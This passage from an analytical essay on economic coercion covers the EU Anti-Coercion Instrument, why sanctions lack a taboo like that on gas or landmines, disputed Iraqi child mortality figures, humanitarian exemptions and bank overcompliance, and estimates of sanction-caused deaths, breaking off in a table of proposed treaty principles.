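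Both points matter for Russia's frozen reserves. Many lawyers treat the freeze as a countermeasure because foreign central banks normally have legal immunity. Russia did not invade the countries that hold most of the money, but the freeze is at least easy to reverse. Spending the assets would be much harder to defend as a countermeasure, because Russia could not get them back by complying.

The distinction favours states that control something valuable they never promised to supply. They can withhold it as retorsion without alleging a breach by the target, whereas a state bound by treaty to supply it must first identify one.

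### Laws against other countries' coercion

The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument took effect in December 2023. It grew out of American tariffs on European steel and American threats against companies building the Nord Stream 2 gas pipeline, and China's pressure on Lithuania was the immediate trigger, according to the German Marshall Fund's *The EU’s Anti Coercion Instrument*. Under the instrument, a foreign country commits economic coercion when it uses or threatens measures affecting trade or investment to make the EU or a member state adopt, change or drop a particular act, and so interferes with the target's legitimate sovereign choices. The EU must also consider how severe the pressure is, whether it is part of a pattern, and whether the country is acting on a concern that other countries recognize as legitimate.

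The European Commission examines a suspected case, normally for up to four months. If it finds coercion, it asks the Council of member states to confirm the finding by a qualified majority, meaning at least 15 of the 27 members representing at least 65% of the EU's population. The EU then tries to persuade the other country to stop. If that fails, it can impose tariffs, limit imports and exports, exclude foreign companies from public contracts or restrict investment. If these responses breach the EU's own obligations, it defends them as countermeasures.

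The Council vote is hard to win because coercion usually falls on a few countries. The Global Trade Policy Observatory's *Putting a Price on Economic Coercion* counts 27 public episodes against EU members since 2016. The broadest episode affected seven members, and 12 members do not appear in the data. In every case, the targets needed the votes of countries that had suffered little and might have to share the cost of retaliation. The paper proposes letting the Commission decide whether coercion has occurred, while member states keep control over the response.

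The EU considered using the instrument against American tariffs in 2025 but did not (Fortune, 2026). The Greenland threat in January 2026 was a much clearer case of coercion. French President Emmanuel Macron favoured using the instrument, and the chair of the European Parliament's trade committee expected lawmakers to request an investigation (Gijs and Griera, 2026). Most member states were still sceptical (Associated Press, 2026). Trump then withdrew the threat, so the instrument remained untested. The possibility that the EU would use it may have influenced him, but the EU was also preparing ordinary tariffs on about $100 billion of American exports, and nobody can separate the two effects.

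In November 2026 it was still uncertain whether the members would agree to use the instrument. Zurstrassen and Schaupp argue in *Europe needs new trade tools* (2026) that the EU already has what it needs against coercion and lacks only the political will. The Commission planned to present a further instrument on 9 December. It would let the EU restrict access to its market quickly, before completing an investigation, according to B.T.'s *EU-Kommission er snart klar med nyt handelsinstrument over for Kina* (2026). The trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, called it country-neutral, though the main concern was competition from China.

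The Anti-Coercion Instrument covers only pressure on the EU or its members, whether from friends or rivals. The EU does not judge its own sanctions by the same definition. It could defend many of them on Milanovic's reasoning, because they demand that the target stop breaking international law. Its position is still awkward, though. When the Commission proposed the instrument in 2021, it described serious economic coercion as already prohibited by international law, yet EU members vote against General Assembly resolutions that say much the same about Western sanctions.

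The United States, Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan and New Zealand issued a joint declaration against trade-related economic coercion in June 2023. They named no country, but the practices they described, such as disguising political pressure as routine regulation, closely match China's treatment of Australia and Lithuania. They objected to measures that a state uses in an "abusive, arbitrary, or pretextual manner" to influence another government's decisions. Openly announced sanctions with a stated security purpose can easily fall outside that description. The declaration is not binding and creates no independent body to decide what is abusive.

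Japan's 2019 controls on chip materials, which its government presented as routine export licensing, come close to what Japan condemned in the 2023 declaration. The Greenland tariff threatened by the United States is even harder to reconcile with the declaration, because one of the eight countries targeted was Britain, a fellow signatory.

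## Why has no taboo formed against economic coercion?

A norm against economic coercion may be possible even though governments that condemn the practice continue to use it. Italy signed the 1925 Geneva Protocol against poison gas and used gas in Ethiopia ten years later, yet the norm against gas survived. A stigma can also form without a legal ban, as the one on nuclear weapons did. Six overlapping obstacles may explain why economic coercion has no similar stigma, though some explain much more than others.

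### No obvious line to cross

Economic pressure can grow out of ordinary trade policy by small steps. Suppose a country supplies nearly all of a refined metal that its neighbour's factories need. The neighbour uses 1,000 tonnes a year and keeps a 30-day stock. The two governments quarrel, and over the following year the supplier tightens its export rules. The figures in this table are invented.

| Step | What the supplier does | Effect on the neighbour | Ordinary reason for the same step |
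|---|---|---|---|
| Price rise | Taxes exports at 15% | Factories pay more | Raising revenue |
| Slower permits | Takes 60 days over each permit instead of 10 | Factories stand idle for 20 days | Safety checks |
| Quota | Caps exports at 900 tonnes a year | A tenth of the supply disappears | Conserving a mineral |
| Licence | Asks who will use the metal and refuses half the requests | Supply falls to about 450 tonnes | Keeping the metal out of weapons |
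| Cut-off | Refuses every request | Supply ends | A shortage at home |

The slower permits interrupt deliveries for 50 days, and the neighbour's stocks cover only 30. The supplier needs no new law to cut off supplies, because officials who already issue licences can stop approving them. It also never has to state a demand. By the end, the neighbour may be sure it is under pressure, but it cannot identify the day when trade policy became coercion.

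The United States restricted its trade with Japan in much this way before the Pacific War. In late 1939 President Roosevelt began with a "moral embargo" on aircraft sales, and over the next year he extended it to many metals and raw materials, according to CIMSEC, a maritime security organization. He left out oil because restricting it seemed too dangerous. In July 1941 he froze Japan's assets, so Japan needed a licence to pay for American oil. Dean Acheson, a State Department official, was slow to approve the licences, and the freeze became an oil embargo, according to Friar Musings' *When Dialogue Became Distraction*.

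Tariffs raise the same difficulty. Open Forum's *Economic coercion requires a unified response* notes that the United States had mainly used tariffs to correct what it saw as unfair trade. In 2025 it used the same tool to make different demands, putting a 50% tariff on Brazil over a domestic political dispute and on India for buying Russian oil.

Yet some economic measures do have clear thresholds. A bank is either connected to SWIFT or not, and a central bank either can or cannot use its reserves. Governments have disconnected banks and frozen reserves without much hesitation. An unclear threshold can also become clearer over time. BackStory's *Segment from Rules of Engagement*, a radio interview with the political scientist Richard Price, likens the first ban on gas to a dotted line that decades of non-use turned into a solid red one. Economic measures have never gone unused for that long.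 The lack of a clear threshold is therefore a good explanation for why there is no taboo on economic pressure in general, but it doesn't explain why governments have failed to stigmatize the few measures that are easy to identify.

### The freedom not to trade

A country whose supplier has stopped selling must first show that it had a right to the goods, while a country that has been bombed needs to show only who dropped the bomb. In 1986, the International Court of Justice rejected Nicaragua's general complaint about American economic pressure and upheld its economic claims only where a treaty had promised it trade.

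The law gives little help to those who complain of economic coercion. White, in *Countermeasures and Sanctions*, finds fairly clear rules for countermeasures and for sanctions by international organizations, but a grey area between them where regulation is rudimentary and arguably nonexistent. Most of the economic pressure that states apply on their own falls in this grey area. Challenges to such pressure since 1945 have largely failed, according to the LPE Project's *Meddling with International Relations*.

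But this freedom is not a permanent part of sovereignty. In the nineteenth century, governments kept repaying loans to countries they were fighting and signed treaties that protected private property from seizure (Farrell 2022, *The Modern History of Economic Sanctions*). Many people then thought that war should not interfere with commerce. These rules mostly protected existing property and contracts and did not oblige anyone to sell, but they show that states can treat private trade as partly off limits even when interrupting it would help them.

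The freedom not to trade does not cover every form of economic coercion. A state that freezes another's money is holding its property, and a state that penalizes third countries is interfering in trade it is not a party to. No taboo has formed against these practices either, although they go beyond refusing to sell. The legal default puts victims at a disadvantage, but it explains only a modest part of why no taboo exists, since a strong enough norm could change the default.

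### Slow harm and disputed blame

Economic pressure usually kills through a long chain of events. A central bank loses access to its reserves, the currency falls, imported parts become more expensive, a city postpones repairs to its water system, and some months later children fall ill. At several points, people in the target country make choices that affect the outcome. Millar and Tilahun describe how governments that impose sanctions use these choices to argue that the target government's own policies cause the suffering.

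The UN embargo on Iraq after its 1990 invasion of Kuwait produced this dispute. Iraq's economy shrank sharply and its water and sanitation systems decayed. Critics blamed the embargo, while its defenders blamed Saddam Hussein, who rejected the first offers to let Iraq sell oil for food and medicine and agreed to such a scheme only in 1996. Both arguments had merit, so it was hard for either side to shame the other.

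Hundreds of thousands of people died of hunger and disease in Germany and the Ottoman Empire during the Allied blockade of the First World War, but even a century of research may not settle how many of those deaths the blockade caused. Harrison (2023), reviewing Nicholas Mulder's history of sanctions, *The Economic Weapon*, objects that the book does not adequately separate the effects of the blockade from those of combat, mobilization and Germany's countermeasures. Germany's food situation improved in the last summer of the war, while the blockade was still in force.

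Officials are also far from the harm they cause. A clerk who refuses a shipping permit does not see anyone die. William Arnold-Forster, who had worked on the British blockade and wrote with horror about its effects, remarked that pens were much cleaner instruments than bayonets.

Iraq is also the best evidence that a stigma can form even when blame is disputed. Many governments came to regard complete embargoes as unacceptable because of what happened there, though they never agreed on who was responsible. Slow harm seems to delay condemnation more than it prevents it. For much economic coercion, the obstacle to a taboo is simpler, because the harm is not horrifying. China's duties ruined some Australian winemakers' plans, but nobody could have built a movement around commercial losses like these.

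### The peaceful alternative to war

The people who designed modern sanctions thought of them as a deadly weapon. *The Economic Weapon* (Mulder 2022) traces sanctions to the Allied blockade in the First World War. Before the war, German steelmakers could order manganese from Brazil through an agent in London, pay with a bill in sterling and ship it on a vessel that burned British coal. Britain and France learned to follow such chains and break them, as Schaefer, Coates and colleagues (2022) recount in their *Book Forum* discussion of the book.

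Mulder thinks the blockade was a secondary cause of Germany's defeat, but after 1918 both sides believed it had been decisive. At the Paris peace conference, Lord Robert Cecil, Britain's former minister of blockade, and Léon Bourgeois, a former French prime minister, proposed giving the same weapon to the new League of Nations. Article 16 of the League's Covenant required members to cut all trade and finance with any member that went to war in breach of its promises. States had isolated their enemies before, but Mulder thinks it was new that they could now isolate a country in peacetime, without declaring war on it.

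President Woodrow Wilson called this "a terrible remedy" and recommended it because it would take no lives outside the target country. The word "sanction" also helped, because it had usually meant a penalty for breaking a law and so presented economic pressure as law enforcement. German and Italian leaders rejected the word and kept speaking of blockade. In Farrell's summary, economic warfare against civilians had been off limits even in war, then became an accepted way of fighting, and finally became a way to avoid fighting.

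Women's peace organizations did object to economic coercion, warning repeatedly about hunger. The American campaigner Emily Greene Balch pointed out that the elites of a target country could always protect themselves, and some League officials concluded that the strategy should therefore be to make the wider population suffer. They accepted that suffering because they had just lived through a war that killed millions of soldiers. In 1945 the UN Charter kept sanctions, allowing the Security Council to order economic measures before turning to force.

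This history explains how economic pressure became respectable, but it fits many present uses badly. In January 2025 Trump threatened Colombia with tariffs because it had refused to accept deported migrants, and Colombia quickly gave way, as The Japan Times (2025) reported. Nobody thought the alternative was war. A Tufts University commentary quotes a 2021 US Treasury review that called sanctions "a tool of first resort", which is nearly the opposite of what Wilson had in mind. Sanctions became respectable as a defence against invaders, and that respectability seems to have spread, mostly by habit, to disputes without fighting.

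It has not spread everywhere, though. China denied stopping rare earth shipments to Japan, and Japan denied punishing South Korea. Some of this caution comes from trade law, but governments also tend to hide what they expect others to condemn. There is probably a weak norm against pressuring a country without a good public reason. Of the six explanations, the history of sanctions as a substitute for war best accounts for the norm's weakness, because condemning economic coercion altogether means condemning its best uses too.

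### Who gains and who objects

Strong states have little reason to stigmatize a weapon they use better than anyone else. In *Weapons Against the Weak*, the law professor Bâli describes sanctions as a tool that states in the Global North can use far more than others, mostly against states in the Global South. The governments that complain about this at the United Nations can do little to punish stronger states for ignoring them.

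The behaviour of Western governments since about 2020 supports this account. When China began using its market as a weapon, they took up a complaint that they had resisted for decades. Cohen (2025) observes in *The International Order, International Law, and the Definition of Security* that American and European readings of the law on coercion now resemble those of developing countries. China moved the other way by closely copying parts of US sanctions legislation in its 2021 Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, according to LPE Project's *Economic Coercion in a Multipolar World*.

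Western governments now complain about economic coercion, but Cogan (2024), in *Two Approaches to Economic Coercion*, notes that their joint statements in 2023 avoided calling anything illegal. He distinguishes attempts to regulate economic coercion from attempts to abolish it. A government that wants to keep its own sanctions can support regulation but not abolition.

The nuclear taboo is a strong counterexample to any theory that gives powerful states a veto over norms. Tannenwald shows that it formed partly against American wishes. But most of the states that condemned nuclear weapons did not have any.

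Opponents of economic coercion often support it for their own causes, and China and Russia practise it themselves. Nossal (1989) points out that Ronald Reagan and Margaret Thatcher denied that sanctions could work against apartheid South Africa but embraced them against the Soviet Union. African and Asian governments were selective too. In 1962 they led the UN General Assembly in asking all members to boycott South African goods and stop exporting to the country. They had good reasons, and many people now think of those sanctions as one of the better uses of economic pressure. But a movement whose members want to use economic coercion themselves is unlikely to persuade others that it is unthinkable, and this is a bigger obstacle to a taboo than the objectors' weakness.

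### Private hands

Governments rarely stop a payment or a ship themselves. Coffey (2022), in a review of *The Economic Weapon*, explains that during the First World War Britain found it cheaper to publish blacklists and leave companies, ships and banks to prove they did not belong on them. Modern sanctions rely on the same fear of being blacklisted, which leads firms to do more than the law requires.

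A bank might earn $20,000 a year by handling payments for a company that legally exports medicines to a sanctioned country. If the bank sees even a one in 10,000 chance each year of a $500 million penalty for some mistake, its expected loss is $50,000 a year, and it will drop the customer, although neither the bank nor any official wanted to stop the medicines. Millar and Tilahun report that banks and shipping companies sometimes leave a sanctioned country entirely, which cancels the effect of the exemptions for food and medicine. Abraham Newman told The Signal (2026) that less scrupulous businesses then take their place.

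Firms may act before governments do. In the spring and summer of 1935, months before the League's sanctions began, lenders and traders lost confidence in Italy's ability to pay its debts. Mulder notes that this amounted to a boycott.

When many people each refuse a small piece of business, it is hard to say who did the harm. This cannot explain much, however, because customs officers collect tariffs without any help from banks, and coercive tariffs carry no taboo either. Private firms can also be easier to shame than governments. Motorola, for example, promised in the 1990s to stop supplying parts for landmines after campaigners exposed the trade. Relying on private firms makes sanctions harsher and the governments that impose them harder to blame, but it probably would not protect a practice that people already thought was wrong.

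### The test of gas and landmines

Chemical weapons and landmines acquired a stigma even though they were useful and many armies had them. Usefulness and widespread possession therefore cannot be enough to prevent a stigma.

The ban on poison gas began almost by accident. In 1899 a conference at The Hague outlawed shells that spread asphyxiating gas, although nobody had yet developed one. According to Price and Tannenwald's *Norms and Deterrence*, delegates agreed because they thought the ban unimportant. When Germany released chlorine in 1915, it argued that gas was no crueller than blowing soldiers apart. An American senator later defended gas as a humane weapon that would blind enemies for an hour instead of killing them. After the war, chemical companies and army departments exaggerated the danger of gas to win tariffs and budgets, which frightened the public into supporting a ban. At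 the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, a committee of experts advised treating gas like any other weapon, but the American secretary of state pushed through a complete prohibition.

Later governments stopped defending gas as humane. Iraq used it against Iran in the 1980s, but admitted this only in the last year of the war and claimed an exceptional need to defend its territory. The taboo is not absolute. Carnegie Council's *The Rise and Fall and Rise of Chemical Weapons* counts uses in almost every decade, and E-International Relations' *Syria and the Future of the Chemical Weapon Taboo* reports that the Allies came close to using gas in the Second World War. But hardly any government now says that using chemical weapons is acceptable.

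Landmines were used for much longer before they became stigmatized. In the mid-1990s about 130 states stockpiled anti-personnel mines, and generals considered them a cheap way to protect a position. Campaigners and a group of mostly small and middle-sized states produced a treaty banning them in 1997. More than 160 countries joined, though the United States, Russia and China did not. The stigma is weaker than the one on gas. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided in 2025 to leave the treaty because they feared Russia.

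| Possible obstacle to a taboo | Gas | Anti-personnel mines |
|---|---|---|
| No clear threshold | Small: mainly disputes over tear gas | Small: a mine is a recognizable object |
| Lawful unless banned | Small: the ban came before the weapon | Large until 1997 |
| Slow harm, disputed blame | Small | Medium: mines kill for years after a war |
| A reputation as humane or protective | Large at first | Medium |
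| Powerful states that want to keep it | Large | Large |
| Private firms that carry it out | Small: they only made it | Small: they only made them |

The comparison most weakens the arguments from power and legal freedom, since campaigners overcame both obstacles. It also weakens the argument from humaneness, since gas became taboo despite its reputation as humane. The lack of a clear threshold is the most plausible explanation, because neither campaign had to define a forbidden act that looked the same as ordinary business.

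A clear threshold is not enough to create a taboo. Between the world wars, states agreed that submarines must not sink merchant ships without first getting the crews to safety. The rule was clear, but the main naval powers abandoned it in the Second World War.

Gas and mines are also easier to replace than economic coercion, a difference none of the six explanations covers. An army that gives up gas still has artillery, and one that gives up mines can watch its perimeter in other ways. A government that gave up economic pressure would often have no option between protesting and going to war. This lack of alternatives keeps sanctions legitimate even among people who dislike them, and together with the missing threshold it is probably the main reason no taboo has formed.

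### Would a taboo be a good thing?

Many supporters of sanctions are glad there is no taboo because they think economic pressure replaces violence. The League's early record provides some evidence for this view. In 1921 the threat of sanctions under Article 16 helped stop a Yugoslav attack on Albania, and a few years later it helped end a Greek attack on Bulgaria. Mulder also suggests that an American threat to hold up oil shipments persuaded Francisco Franco to keep Spain out of the Axis. All three targets were fairly weak, and none lost much by giving way.

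The same threat may have encouraged stronger states to go to war. After Italy invaded Ethiopia in 1935, 52 of the League's 58 members imposed sanctions. They stopped buying Italian goods so that Italy would run out of gold and foreign currency, and expected the summer rains to slow its army. Italy won before its money ran out. Adolf Hitler watched this and in 1936 began a four-year plan to prepare Germany to withstand a blockade. Part of the solution was to conquer land with grain and oil. He reportedly said that he needed Ukraine so that nobody could starve Germany out again.

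Mulder argues that fear of sanctions pushed Germany, Italy and Japan towards conquest. This argument should not excuse them, since Hitler had written in the 1920s about taking land in the east, long before the League imposed sanctions on anyone. Harrison's version is easier to defend. He thinks the evidence shows that fear of sanctions influenced how these states planned their wars and when they began them.

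Japan in 1941 is the hardest case for those who see sanctions as a substitute for war. In July its troops occupied southern Indochina, from which they could threaten British Malaya and the oil of the Dutch East Indies. The American embargo that followed cut off 80% of Japan's oil. To get it back, Japan would have had to leave both Indochina and China. *Japan's Decision for War in 1941* (Record, 2009) concludes that the embargo provoked Japan instead of cowing it. American officials had assumed that no rational government would attack a country with ten times its industrial strength. Japan's leaders thought that their position would worsen with time and that giving up the empire would be a humiliation, so they chose to fight soon.

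The economist Elizabeth Schumpeter, who had studied Japanese industry, had warned that sanctions would make Japan take by force what it could no longer buy. Her reasoning suggests that economic pressure is most dangerous when the target is strong enough to fight, its army can capture the source of what it lacks (an oilfield, for example, but not a payment system), and its leaders will not accept the terms for ending the pressure.

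Record nevertheless names Japanese aggression as the root cause of the war, and thinks war was probably inevitable by the end of 1941. A taboo on embargoes would have required the United States to keep selling fuel to an army that was conquering China, which few people would call a more peaceful policy. Continued sales might have delayed the attack on Pearl Harbor, but they would have left Japan better supplied when war came.

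Sanctions can also prepare the way for a war that the governments imposing them are already considering. The Security Council embargoed Iraq in August 1990, and by January 1991 an American-led coalition was bombing it. The war was easier to justify because the Council had tried economic pressure first.

A complete taboo would therefore do more harm than good, since it would protect invaders along with their victims. A narrower stigma on the cruellest measures, such as starving civilians, is easier to justify, but it could make every other sanction look acceptable. In Duck of Minerva's *Taboo or Not Taboo* (2013), Price admits that the taboo on gas has helped to make conventional weapons seem normal. He supports it anyway, even though he doubts that dying from gas is worse than dying from other weapons.

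Chachko and Newman (2025), in *Building norms of economic coercion*, would judge each measure by who decides on it, for what purpose and by what means. They presume that measures are legitimate if many states adopt them for a common good, and are suspicious of those that one state imposes for narrow reasons. The League's sanctions on Italy meet that standard, but the Greenland tariff does not. The standard is less useful for judging how dangerous a measure is. The United States, Britain and the Dutch government in exile all cut off Japan's oil in 1941 to stop a war of conquest, so a norm that allowed only legitimate coercion would probably have allowed that embargo too.

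## Where have limits on economic coercion taken hold?

Governments have accepted some limits on economic coercion, though no taboo covers it as a whole. They have largely given up complete embargoes, and many now exempt humanitarian aid from their sanctions. Both changes owe much to the effects of the embargo on Iraq in the 1990s.

### Iraq and the child mortality figures

The UN embargo of August 1990 stopped nearly all trade with Iraq. Iraq imported about 70% of its food, and its government began rationing at once. Early in 1991, six weeks of bombing wrecked much of the country's power, water and sewage systems. Income per head fell from around $3,500 to under $700, according to MERIP's *The public health impact of sanctions* (2000).

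Reports of children's deaths turned opinion against the embargo on Iraq. In 1995 researchers estimated that sanctions had killed 567,000 children, based on a small survey in Baghdad for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. Saddam Hussein's government supplied the interviewers. When teams with foreign supervisors returned in 1996 and 1997, many mothers did not confirm the deaths, and some of the recorded deaths turned out to be miscarriages or stillbirths. The Nation's *A Hard Look at Iraq Sanctions* notes that the press covered the original figure widely but ignored the researchers' later disavowal.

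Unicef ran a much larger survey in 1999, covering 24,000 households in the centre and south of Iraq. It indicated that deaths of children under five had risen from 56 per 1,000 births in the late 1980s to 131 in the late 1990s. Unicef's director said that 500,000 fewer children would have died between 1991 and 1998 if mortality had kept falling as it had in the 1980s. An independent panel found no problems with the data. Tony Blair later used a similar figure to defend the 2003 invasion, saying that removing Saddam had brought the rate down from 130 to 40.

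The 1999 figures were false, as Dyson and Cetorelli (2017) explain in *Changing views on child mortality and economic sanctions in Iraq*. Three large surveys after 2003 asked women across the country about every child they had borne. All three put the child death rate for 1995–2000 at around 40 per 1,000 and showed only a slight rise in 1991. The rate in the first survey was so low that its organizers sent interviewers back to every household, but it was still surprisingly low. Dyson and Cetorelli conclude that the Iraqi government, which had supplied the field staff in 1999, rigged either the interviews or the data entry to get the sanctions lifted. The UN has since raised its estimate of Iraqi life expectancy in 2000–2005 from 57 years to 70.

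The later surveys rule out a sudden doubling of child deaths under the embargo, but the embargo may still have prevented an improvement. From the early 1980s child mortality fell much more slowly in Iraq than in neighbouring countries, and by 2010–2015 it was about twice as high. Dyson and Cetorelli blame Saddam's rule as a whole and think sanctions played a very small part. The surveys are not enough to establish this, because Iraq went through a war with Iran, a bombing campaign, two uprisings and an embargo in little more than a decade.

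By the time the fraud came to light, sanctions policy had already changed. Millar and Tilahun describe how expert meetings in the late 1990s and early 2000s, known as the Interlaken, Bonn-Berlin and Stockholm processes, redesigned sanctions to hit leaders rather than whole populations. These targeted sanctions freeze the assets of particular people and companies, ban individuals from travelling or stop arms sales. The Security Council has not put a new country under a complete embargo since Haiti in 1994, though its sanctions on North Korea eventually covered most of that country's exports.

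The move to targeted sanctions lasted even after its best-known evidence was discredited, probably because the case for it never depended on one number. Ordinary Iraqis had clearly become much poorer while Saddam stayed in power, so the embargo looked cruel and ineffective. Targeted sanctions also suited the governments that imposed them, which could claim to be punishing only the guilty.

But Moret, who studies the humanitarian effects of sanctions, observes that some governments returned to broad restrictions on finance and energy in the early 2010s, and that a few of these are in practice complete embargoes. American sanctions on Syria grew into a near-total ban on trade.

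### Food, medicine and relief

The law of war protects civilians' supplies most strictly. Under the Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949, states must normally let medical supplies for civilians through a blockade, along with essential food for children under 15 and pregnant women. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions forbids starving civilians as a method of warfare, or destroying the crops and water supplies they need to survive. Starving civilians is also a war crime under the statute of the International Criminal Court. During the First World War, by contrast, the Allies openly blockaded food.

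Most of these rules apply only in armed conflict. An army that destroyed a city's waterworks could be committing a war crime, while a government whose peacetime sanctions deprived the same waterworks of spare parts would probably face no legal consequences. Millar and Tilahun consider this gap the main problem with the present law.

The best-known peacetime standard is FAO's *Rome Declaration on World Food Security*, a political promise, not a treaty. In it, governments at the World Food Summit in November 1996 agreed that "food should not be used as an instrument for political and economic pressure". In the next sentence, they urged states to avoid unilateral measures that endanger food security and break international law, but this is as vague as the similar wording in General Assembly resolutions.

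A US law passed in 2000 exempted food and medicine from most unilateral American sanctions, although exporters still need licences for some countries. American farmers had lobbied for the exemption because earlier embargoes, such as President Carter's 1980 ban on grain sales to the Soviet Union, had cost them customers. The exemption is easier to keep because it also benefits exporters.

In December 2022 the Security Council extended this protection to humanitarian aid under all UN asset freezes. Resolution 2664 permits the payments, goods and services needed to deliver aid or meet basic human needs. It also covers future freezes unless the Council decides otherwise, as the United Nations' *Adopting Resolution 2664 (2022), Security Council Approves Humanitarian Exemption to Asset Freeze* (2022) reports. Fourteen members voted for it, including Russia, which had invaded Ukraine ten months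 earlier. India abstained because it feared that terrorist groups would pose as charities. Ireland and the United States introduced the text, and 53 states co-sponsored it, according to Chatham House's *Humanitarian exceptions* (2022). HLS PILAC's *Res. 2664 Interpretive Note* (2023), from a Harvard Law School programme, treats the resolution as binding, which would require governments to allow the aid it covers.

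The exemption originally applied to the sanctions on Islamic State and al-Qaeda for only two years. In December 2024 the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 2761, which made it indefinite for those sanctions too. Global Observatory's *An Indefinite Humanitarian Carve-out for the ISIL/al-Qaida UN Sanctions Regime* (2024) reports that aid organizations, governments and UN sanctions experts had seen no evidence that the exemption led to aid being diverted. The United States, Britain and the EU had meanwhile added similar exemptions to their own sanctions, though the 2022 resolution did not require them to. This is the best evidence that a norm exists, because governments that only wanted to obey the Council could have applied the exemption to UN sanctions alone.

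Both resolutions have large gaps. They cover asset freezes but not trade bans, and they protect aid agencies and their partners but not the ordinary merchants who supply most of a country's food. Russia and China complained in both debates that the Council had not addressed unilateral sanctions. In 2022, China's representative told the Council that those sanctions posed the greatest legal risk to aid agencies.

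### Why exemptions fail at the bank

An exemption permits a bank to handle a payment but does not oblige it to, and banks have good reason to be careful. In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas agreed to plead guilty in the United States and pay $8.9 billion for processing transactions for countries under American sanctions. *Mapping the implementation of compliance, a financial industry quagmire* (2026) describes the penalty as Europe's wake-up call. Many banks therefore refuse even lawful business, a practice known as overcompliance or de-risking.

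Fear of fines is only part of the explanation. Jaeger, in *Overcoming derisking of humanitarian payment channels to regions impacted by sanctions*, sums up the views of experts from 15 international financial institutions. Exemptions differ between countries, so a payment that is legal under one country's rules may break another's. Bank supervisors often know little about the exemptions and expect banks to take no risk. The Financial Action Task Force has also described non-profit organizations as particularly vulnerable to terrorist financing. A bank that applies an exemption correctly may therefore still have trouble with its supervisor.

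International payments also often pass through several banks, any of which can stop them. Suppose a charity's transfer must pass through four banks, and each independently refuses one such payment in five. The chance that it arrives is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. Even if each bank refused only one payment in ten, about a third of the transfers would fail.

Such refusals hindered aid after the earthquake that struck Turkey and Syria in February 2023. Resolution 2664 was two months old, but the main sanctions on Syria were American and European, with their own exemptions. Kanfash (2025), in *Harm by Overcompliance to Unilateral Sanctions*, reports that banks still blocked exempt transfers and froze charities' accounts, leaving some organizations unable to pay local staff or buy medical supplies. Banks that stay in sanctioned countries ask for more paperwork. Aid workers told Caritas (2023), a Catholic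 aid network, that they had to provide details of their staff and partners and, in extreme cases, of the people they were helping.

Kanfash argues that overcompliance is built into sanctions that rely on private firms' fear of punishment. If so, governments have little reason to fully reassure banks.

Jaeger's experts want governments to align their exemptions with Resolution 2664 and to tell supervisors to stop expecting banks to avoid all risk. Millar and Tilahun propose that the US Treasury and American bank regulators jointly promise not to penalize foreign banks for handling exempt aid. Such promises would reduce the risk to banks, but aid transfers would still be unprofitable, so some banks would probably keep refusing them.

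### How many people do sanctions kill?

Rodríguez, Rendón and Weisbrot (2025) estimate in *Effects of international sanctions on age-specific mortality* (The Lancet Global Health) that unilateral sanctions caused about 564,000 deaths a year between 2012 and 2021 (95% confidence interval 368,000 to 761,000). An average of about 106,000 people a year died in battle over the same period.

The study covers 152 countries from 1971 to 2021 and considers sanctions imposed by the United States, the EU and the UN. For each of seven age groups, its basic equation has this form:

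log(death rate) = b × sanctions + controls + country effect + year effect

"Sanctions" equals 1 in a year when a country is under sanctions and 0 otherwise. The controls include income, schooling, democracy and war. The country effect accounts for lasting differences between countries, such as geography, and the year effect accounts for worldwide changes, such as better medicine. b measures how much higher death rates are under sanctions than the rest of the equation would predict. The difference is about 9% for children under five and about 2% for people aged 60 to 80.

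Deaths in sanctioned countries may have other causes, since a coup or a collapsing economy can both provoke sanctions and kill people. Rodríguez and colleagues try to account for this in several ways. They give more weight to unsanctioned countries that resemble the sanctioned ones. They also check the timing, and find no unusual rise in deaths before sanctions begin but a growing one afterwards. Infant mortality is about 6% higher in the first three years of economic sanctions and more than 10% higher after six years.

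Timing alone cannot separate the effect of sanctions from that of a crisis that starts in the same year, so the study also uses countries' voting records at the UN. The United States and the EU are more likely to sanction governments that vote differently from them, and a UN vote should not directly affect anyone's health. If so, the part of sanctions that voting records predict can be treated like an experiment. With this method, unilateral sanctions still have a clear effect on deaths of newborns and infants, but not on deaths in the other age groups. The figure of 564,000 comes from the simpler comparison. Governments that vote against the West may also run their economies worse, although most of the results hold when the study controls for economic policy.

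Another reason for doubt is that non-economic sanctions, such as arms embargoes and travel bans, are also associated with higher death rates in four of the seven age groups. A travel ban on a few generals should hardly affect a country's death rate, so whatever provoked the sanctions may have caused some of the harm. But governments often impose both kinds of sanctions together, and the link with non-economic sanctions weakens when the study's analysis includes both.

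The total also depends on treating very different sanctions alike. The 564,000 deaths are 3.6% of all deaths in the sanctioned countries, which implies nearly 16 million deaths a year there, more than a quarter of the world's total. Applying an average effect to so many people produces a large number even if the sanctions on some of the biggest countries did little harm. But the study may also miss some deaths, because it controls for income and so leaves out part of the harm that sanctions do by making countries poorer.

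The evidence does not show that a UN vote makes sanctions safer. Rodríguez and colleagues find no statistically significant effect of UN sanctions in any age group. They suggest that public debate at the UN may lead to more careful sanctions, but they warn that their data are also compatible with a substantial effect. *Beyond national resilience* (Sajadi, Moradi-Lakeh and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier study by Gutmann and colleagues in which UN sanctions shortened lives by more than American ones did.

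Evidence from individual countries is no easier to interpret. Iran has lived under heavy sanctions for decades, yet Majdzadeh (2026), in *Life expectancy is a late signal of sanctions-related harm*, finds no clear break in life expectancy that coincides with them. He thinks Iran's health system and households absorbed much of the damage, which appeared instead as shortages of medicine, higher costs and interrupted treatment. Santos, Morales-Arilla and Partipilo Cornielles (2026) say most of Venezuela's collapse came before the main American sanctions. *The Role of Sanctions in Venezuela's Collapse* disputes this.

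The evidence that sanctions damage health is stronger than the evidence for any particular death toll. *The impact of economic sanctions on health and health systems* (Pinna Pintor, Suhrcke and Hamelmann, 2023) reviewed 31 studies that estimated effects on health. Most had several possible sources of bias. After the reviewers excluded four studies with unreliable data, 21 of the remaining 27 consistently found harm, and the weaker studies were no more likely to find it than the stronger ones.

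### A proposed convention

In August 2026, Millar and Tilahun proposed a treaty that would apply to both UN and unilateral sanctions and rest on six principles. The table lists each principle, with an assessment of what an outside body could check.

| Principle | What it would require | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| Humanitarian exemptions | Automatic exemptions for food, medicine, water and other basic needs | The wording of the rules, and how long payments and licences take |
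| Distinction | Avoiding sectors that civilians need to survive, and protecting power plants, ports and fuel depots | Which firms and sectors are under sanctions |
| Basic economic integrity | No measures that would foreseeably collapse a currency, public utilities or foreign trade | The collapse, but hardly its cause or what officials foresaw |
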